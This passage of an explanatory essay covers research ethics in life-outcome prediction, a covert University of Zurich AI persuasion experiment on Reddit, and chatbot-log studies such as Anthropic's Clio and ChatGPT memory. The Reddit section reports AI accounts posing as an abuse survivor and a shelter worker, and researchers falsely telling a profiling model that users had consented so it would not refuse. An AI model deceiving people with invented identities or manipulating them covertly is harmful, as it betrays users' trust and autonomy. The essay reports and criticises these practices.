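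Other recent results are more encouraging for forecasters. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on the histories of about 65,000 people beat traditional models across 18 tasks, though a model can beat others and still be wrong about many people. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays that people born in Britain in 1958 had written as children. Schooling has changed since then, so the finding may not apply to today's pupils. Still, it suggests that free text contains information missing from survey answers, and technology companies have years of people's writing.

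### Missing data, poor measurement and chance

To find out why the Challenge's models had failed, some of its organisers interviewed 40 of the families (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They chose many whose children had much better or worse grades than the best model predicted. The lead interviewer for each family did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, so as not to go looking for an explanation.

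They divide a model's error into two parts:

expected squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Y is the outcome, X is everything the dataset records about a person, and f(X) is the model's prediction. The first term is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error because no algorithm can reduce it without different data. The second term is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people.

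The interviews turned up several reasons why children who looked alike in the data got different grades. One was that some children's circumstances changed after the last measurement. Bella had a stable childhood until her father died, her mother became depressed and she began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he got 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother ended the arrangement, but the survey had already recorded the bad term.

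In other cases the survey had missed something that existed at the time. Lola did better than expected, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning and her grandparents gave her a home. No question covered this. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

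These stories are plausible, but they can't show how much of the error each cause explains. Plenty of children lose a parent without failing at school, and anyone who looks into one child's life for long enough will find something that could have affected the grades. The equation is more useful for judging whether the usual remedy, collecting more data, would help. Data on more people reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding variables can reduce irreducible error, but it makes learning harder. Even if each of the Challenge's 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

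PreFer allows a rough estimate of the role of chance, because medical research has measured how likely couples are to conceive in a given month and how often pregnancies fail. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on people's age, partner and intentions, plus this biological luck and failed contraception. A model given all three facts about each person scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey population, depending on how many births contraceptive failure caused. The best real model scored 0.76, so this kind of luck accounts for between a quarter and a little over half of its distance from a perfect score.

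The rest could come from missing data, including health records, which the contest excluded because they are sensitive. It could also come from kinds of luck that the simulation left out, such as break-ups, illnesses and lost jobs. Better data would probably improve the predictions somewhat, but no dataset that ended when Bella was 9 could have included her father's death.

### Decisions based on predictions

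Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024) that poor accuracy is only one reason to distrust systems that predict a person's future and act on the prediction. They examined eight uses of such systems in areas like criminal justice and child welfare, and concluded that the systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promised. Barocas also co-wrote the tyranny of the minority argument, and Narayanan helped run the Challenge.

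Some of their objections are about what the model learns. An agency may want to predict who will commit a crime, but its data record who was arrested, which also depends on where the police patrol. The people in the training data may differ from those the agency later scores, and a model may work worse for some groups than for others in ways that adjusting the algorithm cannot fix.

The other objections would apply even to a fairly accurate model. Knowing that a defendant is likely to miss a court date doesn't tell a court whether jail, a text message or a bus ticket is the best response. People may change their behaviour to get a better score without changing what the score is supposed to measure. They also need a way to challenge a decision, but a claim about the future is hard to disprove, and a serious appeals process would use up much of the money that automation was meant to save. Wang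 and her co-authors conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is justified before anyone uses it.

Judges also make predictions when they decide, without software, who waits for trial in jail. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's could cut the number of people in jail before trial by 40% without any increase in crime, and reduce racial disparities. The estimate is based on past cases, and nobody can observe what the defendants whom judges jailed would have done if released. Still, an R² of 0.2 in the Challenge is no evidence that teachers or social workers would predict better than models, because the Challenge compared models only with the actual outcomes and a simple formula, and didn't ask these professionals to predict the same children's futures.

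The two sides disagree less about accuracy than about what to compare a model with. If the only question is which defendants to release, there is a strong case for using a model that predicts better than judges, even if it is often wrong, but that is not enough if a court could also send reminders or pay for transport. Neither argument gives much support to complicated models. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether a complex model beats a simple one or an expert, and whether the gain is worth the cost. If a few variables do almost as well, an agency could publish a short formula that people can check and dispute, though it would have to leave out the mother's race, which was one of the four variables in the Challenge's benchmark.

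### How the Challenge protected its families

The Challenge gave hundreds of strangers detailed information about poor families, including children. In *Privacy, ethics, and data access*, Lundberg, Narayanan and colleagues (2018) explain how they prepared for this. The parents had given informed consent to social research, and the children had agreed once they were old enough. Princeton's ethics board oversaw both the original study and the Challenge. The study already released its data in tiers. Most researchers received files without geographic or genetic details, and those who needed these details had to pass a stricter review.

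The organisers nevertheless assumed that a determined person could identify some of the families. They thought this person might be a privacy researcher proving a point, a parent curious about the other parent's answers, a troll, a journalist, or a contestant who wanted to look up the right answers. They then attacked their own data by matching it with an outside source, and found that many people were unique in both, so they added small random errors to a few hundred variables, such as height and weight. They had considered methods that guarantee privacy mathematically, but found none that was practical with so many variables.

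The organisers thought that changing the data mattered less than controlling who got it and reducing the incentives to misuse it. They avoided press coverage, offered a trip to Princeton instead of prize money, and did not ask anyone to predict sensitive outcomes such as criminal behaviour. Applicants had to explain their background and motives. About ten applications raised concerns. One applicant, who had experience of re-identifying data, never answered the follow-up questions and so did not receive the file. Successful applicants got an encrypted file and had to telephone for the password.

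Several of these safeguards visibly worked. The attack exposed weaknesses in time to fix them, and a trial run in a Princeton class revealed another risky variable. Nobody can rule out that a family was identified, because a successful attacker might keep quiet, but the organisers had made an attack harder and less rewarding.

They also considered harm to people outside the study, which the Common Rule excludes from ethics boards' assessment of risks. They asked whether governments might misuse the Challenge's lessons about prediction, and discussed the project with an advisory board that included a journalist and a specialist in surveillance law. When Cantrell and colleagues chose their outcomes in 2022, they went further by refusing to predict the answers to two of the survey's questions, about whether a teenager had ever liked a girl or a boy as more than a friend. Their ethics board approved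 the study, but they could foresee harm from models that predict sexual orientation, and no comparable benefit.

A platform could copy some of the Fragile Families safeguards. It could attack its own data to find privacy weaknesses, restrict which employees see the data, and set up a review panel, as Facebook did after 2014. But its users signed up to talk to friends or buy things, and accepting the terms of service is not the informed consent that the Fragile Families parents gave. The platform also usually has no outside board that can stop a study, and no hidden set of answers on which independent teams can test its predictions. The Fragile Families staff kept names and survey answers in separate files, but a platform needs to know which account belongs to whom to operate.

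## The University of Zurich's persuasion experiment on Reddit

The parents in the Fragile Families study had agreed to take part in research. The people in a later experiment on Reddit didn't know they were taking part, although it had also gone before a university ethics committee. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum with almost 4 million members, to test how well AI could change people's minds. For some of the comments, another AI model first guessed the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the person the comment was meant to persuade.

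### Three kinds of AI comment

On r/changemyview, a user posts an opinion and others argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta (∆). The researchers have not named themselves publicly. They described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they later took offline.

Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received a profile of the poster, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software generated 16 candidate replies for each post, and a model chose one through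 a knockout tournament.

The instructions for the profiling model appear in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers told the model to look for clues such as regional slang, first jobs and local sports teams. They also told it, falsely, that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", presumably to stop it from refusing the task.

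According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. The analysis described in the abstract covered only 478 posts.

| Author of the comment | Information used | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | The post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, personalised | The post and the poster's inferred traits | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
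| AI, community-aligned | The post, plus training on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | Whatever they chose to read | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

### What the deltas show

The abstract is good evidence of what the researchers did, and forum members could look up the deltas, which were public. The abstract is weaker evidence that AI is several times more persuasive than people. Posts were randomly assigned to the three AI conditions, which makes those conditions comparable with each other, but not to human commenters, who may have answered different kinds of posts.

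The researchers also excluded 583 of their 1,061 posts because these were no longer on the forum. This may be reasonable, since someone who soon deletes a post has little chance to award a delta, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts. This could matter a lot, because dividing 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives a rate of 7.7%, while the figures in the table imply about 15% for the remaining posts. Even the lower rate is almost three times the human one.

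A delta can also mean several things. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of older debates on the forum, distinguishes posters who abandon their opinion from those who modify it and those who only concede a good point. The researchers who ran the experiment did not follow up with anyone to see whether the change lasted.

Some of the AI comments also relied on invented evidence. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that one account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape and another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. A poster might reasonably give weight to such experience if it were real. The experiment therefore tested AI that could make up a suitable life story. This makes the results relevant to the danger from propagandists, but it also makes the comparison with honest human debaters unfair.

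The results provide almost no evidence on whether inferring people's traits helped. Personalised comments succeeded 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones. If each condition had about 159 posts, a third of the total, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 7 points worse to 9 points better. The abstract doesn't report whether the inferred traits were correct.

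Outsiders cannot fill these gaps. Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments, but it does not record which condition each comment belonged to, so nobody can use it to recalculate the rates in the table. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive with the help of a language model and found that 42.9% of its 1,532 comments claimed a personal, professional or other identity. If about a third of the comments were personalised, some of these claims must have come from the other conditions. Jaidka and Ahmed also found references to identity aimed at the other person in 46.1% of comments, but their examples include phrases like "American tourists", so this figure does not measure how many comments used someone's profile.

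Later experiments support part of the abstract's conclusion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants talked to a person or an AI without being told which. However, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued against people's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Users of r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments, so their reactions may not be typical of people who hadn't.

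### A review that could not stop the study

The abstract states that the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study. The university's account, reported in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), is less favourable. The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the study in April 2024 as one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules.

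This advice was not legally binding. The researchers did not tell the forum's members or moderators about the experiment until they had finished collecting data, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed use of AI. A committee with the power to refuse permission could have required changes, but only to the plan it had seen.

That plan apparently did not include profiling. In *META*, their public announcement of the experiment, the moderators wrote that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The moderators say the switch happened during the experiment, but The Decoder reports that the preregistration, the plan researchers file in advance, already included instructions for the AI to use personal information. In either case, the committee seems never to have judged whether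 the researchers should be allowed to infer a stranger's ethnicity or politics, or how they could treat inferred traits. None of the three recommendations that the university made public mentions such inferences.

The moderators also quoted the researchers as citing a rule that allowed group applications before the details of each study were fixed. Such a rule saves paperwork when the studies are similar, but only one of the four studies involved AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

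It was also unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that nobody at the university was working on it when it ran. Yet the researchers had presented it to the moderators as a University of Zurich study with the university's approval, and the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the apparent profiling but had not opened a formal investigation. She first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals.

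### The complaint and the apology

The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and announced the experiment to the forum on April 26. They asked for a public apology, stronger oversight, and a requirement that researchers get moderators' permission in future. They also asked that the results not be published, arguing that publication would reward the researchers and encourage similar experiments.

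The university at first defended publication. It replied that the insights were important and the risks "minimal", so suppressing the paper would be disproportionate. The committee also said it had no legal power to prevent publication, but it promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. By the end of April, the researchers had decided not to publish. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo. One of them told a colleague that they had received dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025).

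Before that apology, the researchers had defended the design. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) quotes their argument that people who know they are in a study don't behave as they would with a real manipulator, who would not ask for consent. They also said that their 10 to 15 posts a day were negligible in a forum with 7,000 daily posts, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm.

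The first argument is the strongest. Experiments with volunteers may miss how people react when they have no reason to suspect persuasion. But researchers can withhold much of the important information from people who know they are in a study. In the experiments on AI and expert persuaders, everyone gave informed consent, though nobody was told whether their partner was human. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* tested personalisation on people who had agreed to take part in debates. Such studies are less realistic, but they can answer many of the same questions.

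The other two arguments are weaker. Even if the posts are a small share of the forum's total, a single one can matter a great deal to the person who receives it. Despite the checks, The Decoder found that one account had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The bots also blended in less well than the abstract suggested when it reported that users had never raised concerns about AI. The researchers told the forum that Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks.

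### OpenAI's test on the same forum

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness with a downloaded copy of r/changemyview. The models wrote replies to existing posts, and human evaluators judged how persuasive the replies were. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, published in January 2025, includes such evaluations. According to All Global News' *OpenAI Used Reddit to Test AI Persuasion Techniques*, the card placed three OpenAI models in the 80th to 90th percentile of humans.

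The Zurich abstract put its personalised comments in the 99th percentile of users, but that figure is based on deltas and OpenAI's on evaluators' judgements, so the two are not comparable. OpenAI's method can show whether readers find a model's arguments convincing without sending those arguments to people who think they are talking to a human. However, it cannot show whether the original posters would have changed their minds, or how people respond to a stranger who claims to share their experience.

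OpenAI's testing still involved secondary use of people's posts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* notes that OpenAI had an agreement with Reddit to use its content, but that is different from each poster agreeing to help test an AI model. The moderators nevertheless saw a clear difference between using posts as data and manipulating members. One told Retraction Watch that they were happy to give researchers data and help, especially when asked beforehand, but could not accept active manipulation of members.

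### Deception, inference and permission

Posters in all three conditions thought they were debating a person, and some thought that person had survived abuse or treated abuse survivors. This deception would have been just as wrong if the researchers had never profiled anyone.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, sets out when a committee might allow research without consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the value of the knowledge should outweigh the drawbacks. Researchers should then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thinks the false trauma counsellor probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, but admits that a committee might not have foreseen it.

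Inferring users' personal traits was a separate wrong, and labelling every comment as AI-generated would not have removed it. Someone might mention a city in one forum and a religious holiday in another without expecting a stranger to combine them into a profile. The researchers also meant to use the profile to influence that person, who had no chance to see or correct it.

The researchers replied that they had used only broad attributes and a two-step process to protect privacy. Any human debater can also read a poster's public history, but few would study 100 comments before answering a post about teachers' pay, while a model can easily do so for every poster. Inferring traits did less obvious harm than the false identities, since no one has shown that a profile leaked or hurt anybody. But it was harder to justify, because the generic comments could test AI persuasion without it and the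 experiment was too small to show whether profiling added anything.

The experiment would have been wrong in other ways even if the AI comments had been honest, clearly labelled and written without profiles. The researchers experimented on people who had not agreed to take part. They also disregarded their own committee's advice and, if the moderators are right, changed the design without consulting it. Hurst compares a forum to a school, where researchers need the administration's permission. On r/changemyview the moderators had that role, and they wrote that they would have refused.

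Their refusal would also have protected people who never received an AI comment. Asking each participant for consent would not have given the rest of the forum any say. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots. The harm to that trust is hard to measure, and the experiment did not create the problem of undisclosed AI on Reddit.

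## Studies of people's conversations with chatbots

The Zurich researchers had to post on somebody else's forum to study how people respond to AI, but companies that run chatbots already have records of hundreds of millions of people talking to it. They now publish studies based on these records. Some report simple usage statistics, while others include claims about how people work, how they feel and how often they are vulnerable. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a team for this research. On the team's web page, *Societal Impacts*, the company says that it publishes what the team learns and also uses it to improve its products. The same analysis can therefore be used for product analytics and to support a claim about a population, as Facebook's feed experiment was, but unlike that experiment, it doesn't change what users see.

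### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists at OpenAI and David Deming of Harvard, was the largest study of people's conversations with chatbots when it was published. According to the newsletter article *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the researchers drew 1.58 million messages at random from over 1.1 million conversations. A language model then classified the messages, and no researcher read them. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the researchers asked the model, for example, whether each message was about work, or asked for tutoring or personal advice.

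Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports another classification, in which 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% had other purposes, such as personal reflection or play.

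In the study, relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, Deming wrote on the blog forklightning. This contradicts the popular belief that therapy and companionship are the top use of generative AI. An article in *Harvard Business Review* had ranked them first based on posts in online forums, but people who post about their chatbots are evidently not typical of people who use them. ChatGPT users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% is still more than 47 million a day.

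The researchers also inferred users' gender, sorting first names into typically masculine and typically feminine ones to estimate how many users were women. The share of typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. They used the guesses only to calculate these overall percentages.

Harvard's ethics board approved the study of how people use ChatGPT. The sample left out people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their chats. It also left out minors, business accounts and people who were not logged in, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. For some questions, the researchers used a "data clean room", where they could run only approved queries and saw results only for groups of at least 100 users. These are serious precautions, but nobody asked the users about this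 study, and they were eligible because they had not opted out of model training.

OpenAI has since made more ambitious claims. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to AI agents, to describe how such agents change the way people work. It reports that each week, more than 10% of users at some point manage three or more agents at once. Two of the academics on the paper worked as paid contractors for OpenAI.

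Chat logs are also an imperfect record of people's work. Voss (2026), in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks*, reports that Bick and colleagues compared chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft with surveys in which workers said which tasks they used AI for. The correlation was only about 0.1. The phrase "actual tasks" in the title is slightly misleading, because the surveys recorded workers' own accounts, and people can misremember. But the logs showed no use for a category of organisational work that covers 43% of workers, which suggests that the classifier cannot recognise some jobs from what people type.

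### Emotional use and wellbeing

In March 2025, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which reports two studies of emotional use. In the first, the researchers used automated classifiers to search over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as signs that a user was seeking support, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

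The second was a randomised trial approved by an ethics board. For four weeks, 981 volunteers used ChatGPT every day. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Volunteers who talked about personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but tended to depend less on the chatbot emotionally.

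The most alarming-sounding finding was that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but the volunteers decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random too.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own users in *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026). Their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The company surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to usage data, according to *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026). Just under 70% said life was going well or very well. The two results are compatible because the companies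 have different users and measured different things. In Anthropic's study, 72% of the original respondents did not take part in the second survey. The study also had no random assignment, so the link may exist because people who feel in control of their lives use AI more deliberately, whatever effect AI has on them.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on how to study such effects, describes the choice between logs and trials. Logs record what people do in ordinary life but are not designed to identify causes. Researchers can identify causes with a trial, but the volunteers know they are taking part in one.

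### How Clio works

Anthropic does much of its log research with Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) designed so that analysts can study millions of conversations without reading any. A nurse might, for example, ask Claude how to tell her hospital, which she names, that she has epilepsy.

| Step | What the software does | What happens to the nurse's conversation (invented example) |
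|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details | It becomes "asks how to tell an employer about a health condition" |
| Cluster | A program groups similar summaries | It joins other summaries about illness at work |
| Drop small clusters | The program deletes clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts | It stays only if enough other people asked about something similar |
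| Describe | Claude writes a title and a short description for each cluster, again without private details | The title is "Discuss health problems with employers" |
| Audit | Claude reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information | The cluster stays, because its description could fit thousands of people |

For the second step, a language model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then chooses a number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

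Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of summary i, and μᵢ is the centre of its cluster. Clio then sorts the clusters into broader categories that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% in the right category. In a sample of one million real conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at over 10%. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about care for the elderly.

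This gives the nurse a lot of protection. An analyst who sees the final clusters learns that some people worry about telling employers about their health, but not that she is one of them. In a check of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this result mathematically, because Clio produces free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), by other researchers, is about extracting private information from such systems.

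The protection also depends on why Anthropic is running the tool. When the company looks for misuse, it leaves out the last audit and the minimum cluster sizes, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic used this process to find and ban a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. No account is banned automatically because of a cluster. Catching spammers is a good reason to identify accounts, but Anthropic can therefore still link conversations to the people who had them.

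### Vulnerable users

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers looked for conversations that might disempower people, meaning leave them less able to think and act for themselves, for example because Claude confirms a false belief. They automatically classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second.

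Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and posed little risk. The researchers found cases in which disempowerment seemed to have happened, but these were rarer than cases in which it might happen.

Rare events are hard to count with an imperfect classifier, for the same reason that most men flagged by the police's face classifier would be straight. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve a severely vulnerable user, and that a classifier finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. It will flag about 290 conversations, or roughly 1 in 345, and more than two thirds of those flags will be mistakes. These error rates are invented, but they show how an estimate of 1 in 300 could be three times too high even if the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. The estimate could also be too low, since some vulnerable people never mention their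 troubles to a chatbot.

Anthropic can still use such an estimate to decide what to fix, but the same flags could be a poor basis for singling out users.

### What outsiders can check

As with Meta's unpublished studies, a company decides which of its findings the public sees. In Guo's article *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of companies' usage reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, which combines seven datasets that other researchers had collected with users' consent. It has 24,521 conversations between 5,000 people and 52 models, about 2% as many as OpenAI's study used. OpenAI helps somewhat by letting anyone download and reuse the totals in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), but outsiders cannot use them to check how a model classified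 the underlying messages.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies. Teams at Stanford, at Oxford and at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations per team. It could object to a draft only to protect privacy, safety, confidential information or accuracy, so the teams could publish findings that embarrassed it. The Stanford team found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo.

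The teams never saw Claude users' conversations. They could test their questions on WildChat, a public set of chats, but some that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users. Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. Anthropic also altered or removed a few clusters in each study, usually covering 3% to 4% of conversations, and gave the researchers its reasons.

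The appendix describes several weaknesses of the tool. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where there is none. Its instructions also slightly favour clusters that describe harm, so the descriptions can make minor faults sound serious. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The 2024 accuracy tests covered only conversation topics, not judgements about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour.

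This last gap affects the Oxford study most. Its early results suggest that people are more positive in conversations where Claude is warm. But Claude judged both its own warmth and the users' mood from the same text. If it tends to label both itself as warm and the user as positive whenever an exchange is friendly, the labelling alone could produce a correlation. Researchers could check this by asking some users how they felt, or by having people label a sample of conversations from users who had agreed to it.

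An outside group could test privacy more easily. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London the clusters, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and asked them to try to identify someone. They couldn't, but they linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size.

### Whether users agreed

Tamkin and colleagues justify Clio partly by citing Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows the company to analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations. Few users are likely to learn much from such a policy. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues had to develop their own coding scheme to compare six American AI developers' policies on using chats for training.

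For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic sampled users of Claude Code, its programming tool, only if they had opted in to letting the company use their data to improve its models. Anthropic describes no such condition for ordinary Claude.ai conversations, although people probably reveal more about their private lives there. It excluded business customers from both samples.

One argument for not asking users for consent is that nobody can learn anything about a particular user from Clio's clusters. Another is that if only enthusiasts agreed to take part, the results would be less accurate for everyone else. Anthropic counts exposing a person, a small group or an organisation as a privacy harm. It deliberately excludes learning about large anonymous groups, for example that some Claude users are looking for jobs, because that is the purpose of the research.

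A harder case would be a finding that speakers of one language are more often in emotional distress. It would not expose any individual either, but an insurer or employer could hold it against everyone who speaks that language. Tamkin and colleagues mention this risk, and Anthropic's appendix leaves it to whoever designs and approves each study. The federal advisory committee SACHRP had pointed out that most ethics boards would not consider this kind of risk. Anthropic consulted privacy and civil liberties experts while developing Clio, and its lawyers reviewed the outside teams' questions, but neither step replaces an independent body that can refuse a study.

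Companies can also ask people to take part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that nearly 81,000 people accepted an invitation to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. For more recent interviews, Anthropic tells participants that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude, and may share some data with outside researchers or journalists. Volunteers cannot replace a random sample of conversations, but a company could at least tell all its users that it studies conversations for signs of distress, and let them refuse while still using the product.

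### What ChatGPT remembers about a person

The same products also record claims about individuals. ChatGPT's memory stores short notes about a user and draws on them in later conversations, so that the user does not have to repeat information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACM Web Conference, examined these notes in conversation histories donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The histories of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 notes.

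They report that ChatGPT created 96% of the notes without a request from the user. They counted requests by searching the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", so they may have missed some. All the search terms they list are English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Still, the overall finding would change only if they had missed a great many requests.

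GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled 52% of the notes as containing psychological information, and human checkers agreed with its labels about 93% of the time. One note recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. But the category is broad. Almost three quarters of the psychological notes recorded "desires", which include ordinary preferences and goals, while 14% recorded emotions. Users had about 32 notes each on average, roughly half of them psychological, so the headline *ChatGPT Is Building Detailed Psychological Profiles of Its Users* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) fits some of them better than others.

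OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless a user asks. According to GPT-4o's labels, 7% of the notes still contained special category data, most often about health, and 35% of participants had a note about their health. These figures are less certain because GPT-4o and the human checkers agreed only 74% of the time on what counted as personal or special category data.

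Most of the notes recorded information that users had disclosed themselves, so they were not, strictly speaking, trait inferences. GPT-4o classified 77% of the notes as repeating or paraphrasing what a user had written, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but the same process could turn a question about a friend's illness into a note that the user has the illness.

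Memory is more open than most profiling in that users can read, correct and delete these notes, which customers can rarely do with a shop's diabetes score. It also differs from Clio in purpose, since a note is useful only if ChatGPT can link it to the person it describes. Dash told Gizmodo that earlier platforms gathered information about people to sell them adverts, whereas a chatbot may gather more to hold an effective conversation. OpenAI has changed the memory system since the study, so the percentages describe an older version.

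Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewrites questions to reveal less. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a small test with 36 questions, ChatGPT's answers stayed about as useful. Rewriting is sensible for a single question, but it defeats the purpose of memory for someone who wants advice suited to their circumstances.

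### Data donation

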